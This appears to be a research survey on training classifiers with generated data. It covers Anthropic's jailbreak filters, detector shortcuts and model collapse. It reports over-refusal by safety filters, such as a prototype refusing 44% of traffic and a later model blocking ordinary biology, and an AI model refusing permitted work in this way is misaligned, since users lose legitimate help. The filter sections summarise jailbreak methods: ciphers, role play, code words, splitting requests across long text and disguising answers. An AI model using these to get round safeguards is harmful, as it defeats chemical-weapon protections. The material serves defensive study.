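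The last part of the training data is harmless text from other sources, added to reduce false alarms. For the prototype, the team used existing data meant for teaching models which answers people prefer. Later they used a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor. They did not use customers' conversations for this purpose.

The forbidden class in this recipe is therefore entirely generated, while the permitted class mixes generated and human-written text. Having generated text in both classes matters because a filter whose harmless examples were all human-written and whose attacks were all generated could learn to detect machine writing instead of attacks. This is a danger whenever each class has its own source. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), for example, six of the 17 prompt collections are wholly malicious and five are wholly harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a filter for AI agents,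 pairs the classes more closely by using 74 open language models to write risky examples, each with a harmless counterpart in similar wording, so that the filter can't separate them by wording alone.

### How harmless examples help to catch attacks

Sharma and colleagues retrained their filters, leaving out one ingredient at a time. Robustness was more than 40% higher when the training data included the generated harmless text than when it didn't; both versions included the contractor's queries.

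Training on harmless examples can help a filter catch attacks because it allows the developer to lower the decision threshold. Suppose a filter gives ordinary questions about cleaning products a score of 0.8. To avoid blocking them, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.8, so attacks that score 0.7 get through. If training on similar questions lowers the scores of the cleaning questions to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold and catch those attacks without raising more false alarms.

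Removing any one of the three parts of the permitted list also made the filters worse, but the most important part differed between the filter that checks requests and the one that checks answers. More training data improved detection at a fixed rate of false alarms, and more kinds of augmentation generally did too.

Instead of training a filter, a developer could give the rules to a language model and ask it to judge each conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including one version that reasoned before answering and another that received 32 examples from the training data. Their trained filters, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, caught more attacks than any of these versions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. The generated text can contain little beyond the rules and what its generator already knew, so here too the gain seems to come from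 better use of existing information.

The filters did much worse on difficult chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a very hard science test. The team found that larger filters made fewer such mistakes and concluded that the smaller ones don't understand the chemistry well enough. The permitted list may have contributed, since it covers mostly everyday or school chemistry, and the generator had few rules that would lead it to write harmless research-level questions.

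### Paid attackers against the prototype

In the most demanding test of the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that these participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and probably closer to 4,700.

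The participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, across several reports. Many of the better attempts exploited the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

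However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter with a threshold that low is of little practical use, and its resistance to attack is little evidence of what it would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms. An improved version refused about 1.7% of traffic and stopped more of a sample of the same attacks. But the participants had devised those attacks against the old filter, and they might have found others against the new one.

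### Generated attacks and a public challenge

For the later version, which covered only chemical weapons, the team relied on automated tests. Software combined known tricks, tricks found by Anthropic's own testers, and transformations such as ciphers and translation into thousands of attack prompts. A held-out set of 5,681 prompts used only tricks and transformations absent from the augmentation step. The system refused over 95% of these held-out attacks with the filters and 14% without them.

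The team chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many of its generated attacks as possible within set limits on false alarms, so the 95% may be slightly optimistic. Those limits applied to harmless queries from two collections, including WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT. Real text was therefore important to the system even where little of it was used in training.

On 5,000 real conversations from Claude's website, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. They also increased computation by 23.7%. The filters blocked a larger share of chemistry-related conversations. Of 1,000 such conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked another 3.4%.

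No single transformation in the automated test got answers to all ten questions. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a filtered version of Claude to answer eight questions, again about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days, but by the end of the seventh day four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The organisers counted 339 serious participants and about 3,700 hours of work.

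The successful methods included ciphers, role play and harmless code words for dangerous substances. None of these ideas was new, and ciphers and rewording were already part of the augmentation. But the human participants persisted and adapted to each refusal, which a fixed list of generated prompts can't do. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not update the filters during the week. Still, it shows that a 95% average guarantees little when an attacker needs only one working method.

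### What changed in the 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that uses less compute than its predecessor and appears to be more robust, with training data produced in essentially the same way. Before building it, the team found two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long, innocent-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer would miss it.

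The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The team made it by giving the old request filter the answer as well, without any special training. To cut computing costs, they then added a small filter in front that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final system, this first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the language model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

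The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
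| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then exchange classifier | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and almost 30 times less than the old design. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. These savings come from the architecture, newer base models and more efficient software. More training data would not have improved the probe, which did as well with a quarter of the examples as with larger shares.

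The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the old design's rate they would have found three or four, so the difference could be due to chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

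The drop in refusals also has several causes. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final system. But when the team built a system with the old design for the new study, it refused only 0.073%. One likely reason is that they set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries, a stricter limit than in 2025. The new architecture can therefore explain only the remaining drop from 0.073% to 0.05%.

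The team tested the successor's probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, using only people whose exchanges had never been in the training data. This implies that the training data still included real attacks from other people. The researchers also say the filters could be improved further with training data that look more like real traffic, and with generated examples closer to the boundary between permitted and forbidden content.

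### Rewriting the rules for biology

Anthropic's later release of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026 tested the method on a very large public. When a filter is triggered, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic had expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), but an immunologist soon reported that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the same result after its writer asked what protein is.

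A user can't tell from such cases whether the training data were poor, because Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it chooses to block, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. These false alarms result from policy, so better training examples would not remove them unless Anthropic also reduced the margin.

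Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution in August to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, made new training data from it and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. This fits the earlier finding that the permitted list matters a great deal. The whole revision took several weeks, and this speed is the main practical attraction of rule-guided data. Anthropic does not say how much of the reduction came from the narrower boundary. It says the new filter still generally triggers on dangerous requests, but does not give the share it catches.

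### Generated conversations and real messages

Developers can estimate how often a filter raises false alarms by counting how often it flags real traffic, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless. There is good evidence that filters trained on generated text do well on false alarms, at least for Anthropic's filters. Missed attacks are much harder to count because they aren't recorded as attacks. Developers therefore pay people to attack the filter, which is expensive, or test it on more generated text.

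*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems (2026)* shows how misleading tests on generated text can be. The researchers trained a small network to detect attacks that develop over several messages, each harmless on its own. They used generated conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on the same topics. At first, software assembled these from a limited stock of handwritten phrases, and the detector had an AUC of 0.993. The researchers then used a language model to write eight paraphrases of every phrase and retrained the detector on the more varied conversations. The AUC fell to 0.829, because much of the first result had come from recognising particular sentences.

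The detector did even worse on new kinds of attack. When the researchers trained it on two kinds and tested it on a third, the AUC was 0.16 for one held-out kind and 0.08 for another. AUCs this far below 0.5 mean that it usually scored harmless conversations as more suspicious than attacks. Training on four kinds raised these figures to 0.34 and 0.42, still worse than guessing. As with cloned voices, more variety in the training attacks helped, but it did not make the detector reliable on every new kind.

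The researchers then tested the detector on real, harmless chats that people had shared from ChatGPT, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the generated attacks. One version flagged 80% of these chats and another flagged all of them. Scores on the generated harmless conversations did not predict scores on real ones.

With a threshold chosen on 1,000 real chats instead, one version of the detector flagged none of them and still caught every generated attack in the test. Its threshold had moved only from 0.476, where it flagged every real chat, to 0.492, where it flagged none. All the real chats must have scored between those two values, so a slight shift in how people write could cause false alarms again. The researchers also measured the false-alarm rate on the same chats they used to choose the threshold. The other version caught only 64% of the generated attacks once its threshold was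 set on real chats.

Two existing filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, separated the same generated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, although neither had been trained on them. The high scores are probably due more to an easy test than to the quality of the filters. Generated photographs of injuries were easier to recognise than real ones, and generated attacks may be similarly typical of their class.

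A larger model from the Qwen3Guard family did far worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public test collections with their accuracy on 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote and kept private. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B and from 64.8% to 24.1% for Nemotron-Safety-8B, but by only 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The new prompts were few and did not come from real users, and the comparison does not separate filters by how much generated text they were trained on. The filters may also have been trained on some of the public prompts, which would inflate their scores on those prompts. Still, the filters' ranking on the public prompts did not predict their ranking on the new ones, and a developer who chose the filter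 with the best public score would have got one that was wrong on two thirds of the new prompts.

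## When does a classifier learn the generator instead of the class?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 bona fide pictures but only 100 pictures of real attacks, and adds 900 generated attacks to balance the classes. A classifier could get 95% of this training set right by flagging every picture with a generator trace and passing all the others. In deployment it would miss every attack, because a real print or mask has no such trace. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which works on the training data for a reason that does not hold in use.

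If the two classes are the same size, and a share p of the attacks and a share q of the bona fide pictures are generated, the shortcut is right on (1 + p − q)/2 of the training examples. It is perfect when one class is all generated and the other all real. When p equals q, it does no better than guessing, however much of the data is generated. The danger therefore comes from a difference between the classes in the share of generated data, and a smaller difference may have hurt the classifiers trained on the mixed network-traffic data described earlier.

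A shortcut can also form when both classes contain real and generated pictures. *Waterbirds*, a standard test set, mostly shows water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. A developer might add generated pictures of land birds in front of water to prevent this. But as *From Fake to Real* (2023) points out, the classifier can then learn to associate water with water birds in real pictures and with land birds in generated ones. It would then make the same mistakes on real pictures as before.

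### Tampered security labels

*The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, 2024) tested this on a commercial product. Authentic Vision sells holographic labels that show whether goods are genuine. Peeling a label off exposes a diagonal grid, and a customer's phone sends a scan of the label to a network that looks for this grid. Whenever the company changes the label's shape, it has to collect and annotate thousands of new scans, so being able to use generated scans instead would save a lot of work.

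The real training set had 240,075 scans of genuine labels and 19,796 of tampered ones. The team used two generators, a GAN and a diffusion model, to turn factory photographs of labels into pictures resembling customers' scans. They trained a separate copy of each generator for each class and made 50,000 pictures per class. They trained the same detector five times on each of several combinations of these data and tested it on 29,438 real scans of other labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two classes' accuracies, so guessing gives 50%. The ranges cover whole and cropped pictures.

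| Genuine labels in training | Tampered labels in training | Genuine labels recognised | Tampered labels recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99–100% | 83–84% | 91% |
| GAN | Real | 0–12% | 98–100% | 50–56% |
| Diffusion model | Real | 42% | 96% | 76% |
| GAN | GAN | 99% | 63–69% | 81–83% |
| Diffusion model | Diffusion model | 88% | 73% | 81% |

When trained on GAN pictures of genuine labels and real scans of tampered ones, the detector classified nearly every real scan of a genuine label as tampered. All the real pictures in its training set showed tampered labels, so it had learned to treat a real picture as a sign of tampering. Replacing the real scans with GAN pictures of tampered labels raised balanced accuracy by more than 25 points, even though no real data remained in the training set. This improvement is hard to explain unless the detector had been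 using that shortcut.

The diffusion model's figures contain an error. The printed balanced accuracy is 76%, but the average of 42% and 96% is 69%. The printed standard deviations don't fit either, because balanced accuracy varied by 5 points between runs while the two accuracies it averages supposedly varied by at most 1 point. The 42% is the most likely misprint, since 56% would give an average of 76%. With either figure, the detector rejected about half of the genuine labels.

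The team generated the common class, rather than the rare one as most developers would, because they suspected there were too few tampered labels to train a generator well. If the tampered labels had been generated and the genuine ones real, the shortcut would presumably have led the detector to make the opposite mistake and accept labels that someone had peeled off. That failure is more dangerous and easier to overlook, because no honest customer would complain.

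Part of the shortcut may come from resizing rather than from the GAN itself. The team enlarged the pictures for the GAN and shrank its output afterwards, and the results were blurrier than real scans. A detector could have learned to recognise this resizing.

### Why a better quality score did not help

The diffusion model scored far better than the GAN on FID, the usual measure of image quality, where lower is better. Its scores were 11.6 for genuine labels and 11.0 for tampered ones, compared with 22.7 and 35.5 for the GAN on pictures of the same size. Yet when both classes were generated, the diffusion pictures produced a slightly worse detector.

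One reason is that the diffusion model had memorised some of its training pictures. The reported training settings imply that the version for tampered labels went through its 19,796 scans about 1,140 times, compared with about 64 times for the version for genuine labels, which had a much larger training set. For some factory photographs, the model drew the grid in the same corner as in the real scan. Such copying improves the FID score because copies have nearly the same statistics as the originals.

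A detector trained on generated copies scored 81%, compared with 91% for one trained on the originals. Wimmer and colleagues expected the two to match if the copies were perfect. To look for a difference between the copies and the originals, they averaged the logarithms of the frequency spectra (the amounts of fine and coarse pattern) of 5,000 generated pictures and subtracted the same average for 5,000 real ones. A perfect generator would give a result close to zero at every frequency. The GAN's result showed a distinct grid, probably from the way it enlarges pictures internally, and the diffusion model's showed other repeating patterns.

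These patterns also differed between genuine and tampered labels, because each class had its own copy of the generator. Even a detector trained entirely on generated pictures could learn to tell the two copies apart. FID does not detect this, because it scores each class separately. It also compares broad statistics of features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and a faint regular pattern may barely change these statistics.

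Traces may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because the generated tampered labels also lacked variety. The team made 50 pictures from each of 1,000 factory photographs, while the genuine class had 10,000 photographs. The experiment does not separate the effect of low variety from that of the traces. For brain scans, Noriega Cedeño also warns against choosing generated images by their position in a feature space without checking that this helps the particular classifier.

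### Compression and size in AI-image detectors

A detector of AI-generated pictures is supposed to learn the traces that generators leave, because the generated pictures in its training data are actual examples of what it must detect. The training data can still contain shortcuts, because the real and generated pictures usually come from different sources and may differ in file format, size or subject.

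GenImage, a large collection for training such detectors, combines photographs from ImageNet with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are stored as JPEG files, which discard some detail and leave faint marks, and the generated pictures as PNG files, which lose nothing. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on one part of GenImage and tested it on genuine photographs of faces in PNG format. It classified 80.45% of them as real, rising to 94.84% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Genuine photographs contain no generator trace that compression could destroy, so the detector must have learned to associate JPEG marks with real pictures.

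Detectors also learned to use picture size as a shortcut, because each generator makes pictures of a fixed size, while photographs vary. A detector trained on pictures 128 pixels wide recognised most genuine photographs but did worse on very small ones. Even if software first scales every picture to the same size, the scaling leaves marks that depend on the original size.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed both differences. They used only photographs with the most common JPEG quality and a size close to the generated pictures', compressed the generated pictures to the same quality, and took equal numbers of real and generated pictures of each subject. This cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a convolutional network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer. Accuracy fell by about seven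 points when they trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, a generator with the same picture size. This suggests the shortcut had inflated the earlier result.

Many developers instead compress training pictures at random. This helps but doesn't remove the difference, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated pictures only once. Matching the compression in training has limits too. On heavily compressed test pictures, detectors trained on matched files were right only 55% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the original detectors.

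### Pairing each real picture with its own copy

Matching real and fake pictures on format, size and subject one by one leaves any difference that nobody thought to match. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these differences in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* by making the fake pictures from the real ones. They ran each real photograph through the encoder and decoder that many diffusion models use to compress and expand pictures, and labelled the result as fake. The copy has the same subject, size and colours as the original, so the traces left by the decoder are almost the only difference. The vocoded copies of real speech described earlier work in the same way.

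The detectors trained on copies were much less sensitive to resizing than an earlier detector that used the same photographs and the same kind of network. The earlier detector's fakes were ordinary generated pictures of a fixed, mostly smaller size, and it tended to classify generated pictures as real after they were shrunk and real pictures as fake after they were enlarged.

The benefit was largest on altered pictures. The team compressed, blurred, recoloured and resized pictures from Playground, a newer generator, and the earlier detector caught 24% of them. The detector trained on copies caught 61%, or 76% when each photograph was in the same training batch as its copy and cropped identically. Both versions trained on copies also recognised over 99% of the altered real pictures, slightly more than the earlier detector did, so the gains did not come from more false alarms.

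Training on copies also reduced the amount of data needed. With 1,000 real and 1,000 fake training pictures, the detector trained on copies caught 83% of fakes at a false detection rate of 5%, compared with 47% for the earlier method. Making copies takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to generate new pictures, because it skips the step of repeatedly removing noise.

The team also trained a detector without photographs, using abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs and copies of those patterns. It caught 98% to 100% of unaltered fakes from six groups of generators but wrongly flagged 15% of real photographs. A decoder's trace therefore seems much the same whatever the picture shows, but a detector still needs real photographs to learn what they normally look like.

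Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, used the same detector to compare several ways of pairing real and generated images. In one, the diffusion model regenerated each photograph, so the copy carried traces of the noise removal as well as of the decoder. In others, the model replaced an object in the photograph, and sometimes the original background was restored around it. The table gives averages over ten test sets, with accuracy measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

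| Generated pictures in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures made from descriptions of the real ones | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Copies from the encoder and decoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Copies regenerated by the diffusion model | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| The same, plus versions with an object replaced by one of the same kind | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, plus objects of other kinds and stronger distortions | 0.993 | 96.4% |

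Training with copies instead of descriptions raised balanced accuracy by 19 points but barely changed the AUC. The detector trained with descriptions already gave most generated pictures higher scores than real ones, but many of those scores were on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold, and pairing mainly corrected this. A developer with sample pictures from the target generator could have achieved part of the accuracy gain by moving the threshold. Guillaro and colleagues use a fixed threshold because such samples are often unavailable, for instance when a generator is new.

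Replacing objects improved both measures, and it worked best with the regenerated copies. Without object replacement, regeneration added less than a point on average and made the results worse on pictures from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. The final training set had 51,517 photographs and 309,102 generated pictures, six for each photograph, but training drew equally from both classes.

A detector trained on copies can still learn shortcuts. Some of the photographs that Sundara Rajan and colleagues used had once been in the WebP format, and the copies did not reproduce its compression marks. Their detector learned to associate these marks with real pictures, so compressing a fake as WebP helped to hide it. A detector trained on copies also depends on one decoder's trace. The two versions caught only 10% and 26% of pictures from FLUX, whose decoder has a very different design. The final detector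 of Guillaro and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 92% on FLUX, so it caught at least 84% of the fakes, but they expect it to fail on generators that work completely differently.

*Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) calls this dependence on the copying process "artifact bias". To reduce it, the paper adds another kind of paired fake, made by a GAN that restores picture detail. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) instead changes the training method to make the detector rely less on patterns specific to one generator.

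### When generated pictures replace old training data

A classifier may have to learn new classes after its developer has deleted the data for the old ones, perhaps for privacy. If it trains on the new classes alone, it quickly forgets the old ones. Developers can generate pictures of the old classes and mix them with real pictures of the new ones, a method called generative replay. Because all the pictures of old classes are generated and all the others are real, the classifier can take a shortcut and separate old classes from new ones by detecting whether a picture is generated.

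*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) measures how much this shortcut hurts accuracy on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes arrived in ten groups of ten. The researchers used one model to caption the real pictures in detail, and an image generator later redrew the old classes from these captions. Accuracy averaged only 33.27% over the ten stages, and the network mostly assigned real pictures of old classes to the newest group. When the researchers gave the network each picture's group, it chose the right class more than 80% of the time. So it could still recognize the old classes, but it had learned to assign real pictures to new ones.

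A simple calculation in the paper gives the condition for this error. Let a vector s stand for the difference between an old and a new class, and a vector d, at right angles to s, for the difference between generated and real pictures. In the training data, pictures of the new class have features s + d and pictures of the old class have −s − d. A linear classifier trained on them gives each feature a weight proportional to s + d. A real picture of the old class has features d − s, so its score is proportional to

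(s + d) · (d − s) = |d|² − |s|²

A positive score means "new class", so the classifier gets real pictures of the old class wrong whenever the difference between real and generated pictures (d) is larger than the difference between the classes (s). If d is twice as long as s, the score is 3|s|², which is wrong. If d is half as long, the score is −0.75|s|², which is right. The calculation leaves out noise and assumes two classes, but it applies equally to the security labels. It also suggests that this error is most likely when the classes differ only in small details, as a live eye and a good print do.

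The researchers' remedy, called DREAM, removes much of d from the features. They also generate pictures of the new classes, to compare real and generated pictures of the same things. They subtract the average for each source, real or generated, from the features of its pictures. They then find the five directions in which the two sources differ most consistently and shrink the features along those directions by 80%. An extra loss term pulls generated pictures towards the average real picture of their class. The correction is calculated only from the new classes, but it halved the distance between real and generated pictures of the old ones, presumably because the generator leaves similar traces in all its pictures.

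| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain replay | 33.27% |
| Subtracting each source's average | 41.02% |
| Also shrinking the five directions | 67.69% |
| Also using the extra loss term | 69.73% |
| Real data for all classes, without replay | 70.45% |

Removing the five directions completely, instead of by 80%, lowered accuracy from 69.73% to 56.92%. These directions evidently also contain information about the classes, so s and d are not exactly at right angles. Of two standard methods for making distributions alike, CORAL reached only 46% and MMD only 53%. Both match all the generated pictures to all the real ones. Here the two sets show different classes, so matching them may also remove differences that the classifier needs.

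Using two generators for different old classes weakened the shortcut slightly. Plain replay scored 39% on average with two generators and 33% with one. DREAM worked slightly better with one generator than with two, probably because a single set of traces is easier to remove.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct protection is to include real pictures in every class and give every class the same share of generated ones. Equalising the shares can be difficult. In the example at the start, 90% of the attacks are generated, so the developer would have to add 9,000 generated bona fide pictures to the 1,000 real ones, or give the real ones much less weight. Both choices expose the bona fide class to the generator's errors. This remedy can't work for cloned voices because generated speech never belongs in the bona fide class.

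Even a few real examples of each class can help. In the replay experiments, restoring a tenth of the old real data raised DREAM's accuracy from 69.73% to 73.21%, and restoring half raised it to 77.78%. The researchers attribute these gains to a weaker shortcut, but more real data would probably have helped anyway. This approach requires collecting or keeping some of the real data that the generated pictures were meant to replace.

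A developer with some real data for each class can also use the two-stage training described earlier, with balanced generated data in the first stage. *From Fake to Real* proposes this because the classifier then never has to distinguish real from generated pictures within one stage. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares training on a mix of 40,000 generated and 500 real scans with training on the same generated scans first and then on 585 real ones. It concludes that the training order matters more than the composition of the data. But when the generated scans followed the real proportions of patient groups instead of being balanced, the two-stage classifier did worse than one trained on real scans alone.

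Two-stage training requires an additional training run, and finishing on real data can reintroduce its biases. To limit this, *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) trains the network on generated images first, then retrains only its last layer on real ones.

Using the same generator for every class requires no real pictures in the classifier's training set. The generator has to be a single trained network, as with the morphed passport photos described earlier, because the two copies in the security-label experiment left different traces. Balanced accuracy in that experiment was eight to ten points lower than with real data, although a single shared generator might have done better.

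Training this way also never penalizes a classifier for errors on real pictures. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that if the generator misses part of the real distribution, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated data and as wrong as possible on the missing part. No amount of generated data can rule this out. They built such a classifier for pictures from four current generators, and its error was as low as 0.5% on generated pictures but 99.25% on real ones. They had to construct it deliberately, however. Among ordinarily trained networks, those with lower error on generated pictures also tended to have lower error on real ones.

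Paired copies are easy to make but require access to a generator's encoder and decoder, which companies often keep private. They are also useful mainly for training detectors of generated material, which are meant to find the trace. For other tasks, a developer could run the real pictures of every class through the same encoder and decoder, so that the trace no longer separates the classes. This would lower accuracy somewhat, as it did for the ImageNet classifiers described earlier.

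Filtering the traces out of the pictures has the weakest record. Wimmer and colleagues tried two methods that other researchers had devised to hide fakes from detectors. One subtracts the average difference between the frequencies of generated and real pictures, and the other removes conspicuous peaks. With GAN pictures of genuine labels and real tampered ones, the first raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 62% and the second lowered it to 51%. With both classes from the diffusion model, they lowered it from 81% to 65% and 56%. The traces were still there afterwards, and removing peaks had also changed the pictures' colours and brightness. (The results for diffusion pictures mixed with real ones repeat the GAN's figures exactly, probably through a copying error.)

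Filtering the features inside the classifier, as DREAM does, worked much better. The calculation takes less than a minute per stage, but generating the pictures takes about 50 to 100 minutes per stage, depending on the generator. The method also needs real and generated pictures of at least some of the same classes, and someone has to choose how much to remove.

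## What happens when a generator's errors are passed on?

A generator can mislead a classifier even if nothing in its output shows that it was generated. It may never draw a rare injury, or may draw images that don't match their labels, and the classifier learns from these omissions and errors. The errors can also grow when developers train a new generator on the output of an old one. They may do this unknowingly, since generated images and text are spreading through the web and hospital records.

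### How a rare class disappears

Suppose 1% of scans show a rare tumour. A developer trains a generator on 100 randomly chosen scans, and the generator reproduces the proportions in them exactly. The developer then draws 100 scans from it, trains a second generator on those alone, and so on. The chance that the first 100 scans contain no such tumour is 0.99^100, or 37%. Once a set has none, the tumour can't return, because no later generator will learn from an example of it. In other runs of this process, the tumour's share rises by chance to 2% or 3%, so the average over many runs stays at 1% while more and more of them lose the tumour.

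| Sets drawn so far | Tumour lost, with 100 scans per set | Tumour lost, with 1,000 scans per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |
| 20 | 91% | 40% |

Larger sets delay the loss but don't prevent it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this process eventually leaves only one class, and that each class's chance of being the one left equals its original share. The tumour therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing for good. They call the general effect model collapse. In early collapse the generator loses rare cases, and in late collapse its output barely resembles the original data and often has far less variety. Real generators also add errors because their networks can't represent every distribution and training doesn't find the best settings.

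Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a data set of the same size, fine-tuned a fresh copy on that, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well than the first, though still much better than the model had before any fine-tuning. Their output contained more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. The shift toward likely text may come partly from the team's use of beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling at random.

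When the team put a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real data. But the tumour example suggests why real data should help. If ten of the 100 scans in each set are new real ones, a lost tumour has about a 10% chance of returning in each round.

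### What happens if developers keep the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers seldom throw away their old data. In their alternative, each generation's output joins the original data and all earlier output. They compared the two cases for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. With T examples added per generation and noise of variance σ² in the labels, the test error of the nth model is

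σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n, if new data replace the old

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if all data accumulate

If each generation's data are added to the earlier data, the ith generation contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error as the first generation's noise. After ten generations, the squared error is 1.55 times that of the first model, compared with ten times if each generation's data replace the previous data. When data accumulate, the squared error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

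Their experiments mostly agree. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well or better when the stories accumulated. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment contained no human writing. When the team replaced all the data but let the generated set grow to the same size as the accumulated set, models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set does not explain the difference.

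Image generators trained on photographs of celebrities did less well, and their error rose slowly even with accumulated data. The generated faces still differed in sex but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. Rare cases can therefore disappear even when the average error is bounded, and they are often the reason for using a generator. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone, which the factor of 1.64 also implies.

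Accumulation can fail to limit even the average error. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions and with enough examples per generation, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases that violate these assumptions and in which models collapse arbitrarily fast.

### Can 1% of generated data be too much?

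Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict all this by concluding that as little as 1% of generated data can cause collapse. They study a single round of training on a mixture, again for linear regression. The generated examples have the same kind of inputs as the real ones but follow a different rule for the labels. With plenty of data, the mixture adds an error of about

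(generated share)² × (error from training on generated data alone)

This is the squared bias from the earlier lesion-width example. If the generated share is fixed, collecting more data does not reduce this error, and Dohmatob and colleagues call its persistence "collapse". The added error can still be tiny. A generated share of 1% adds one ten-thousandth of the error from generated data alone, 10% adds a hundredth, and 50% adds a quarter. This may eventually matter to a company training on trillions of words. A hospital with 100 scans has so much error from variance that the error added by a 1% share would hardly matter. The hospital may gain from a far larger share, as Shidani and colleagues' U-shaped curve predicts for a fixed number of real examples.

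Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor generated labels generally harm larger models more than smaller ones, presumably because larger models can fit the wrong rule more closely. According to their theory, this pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

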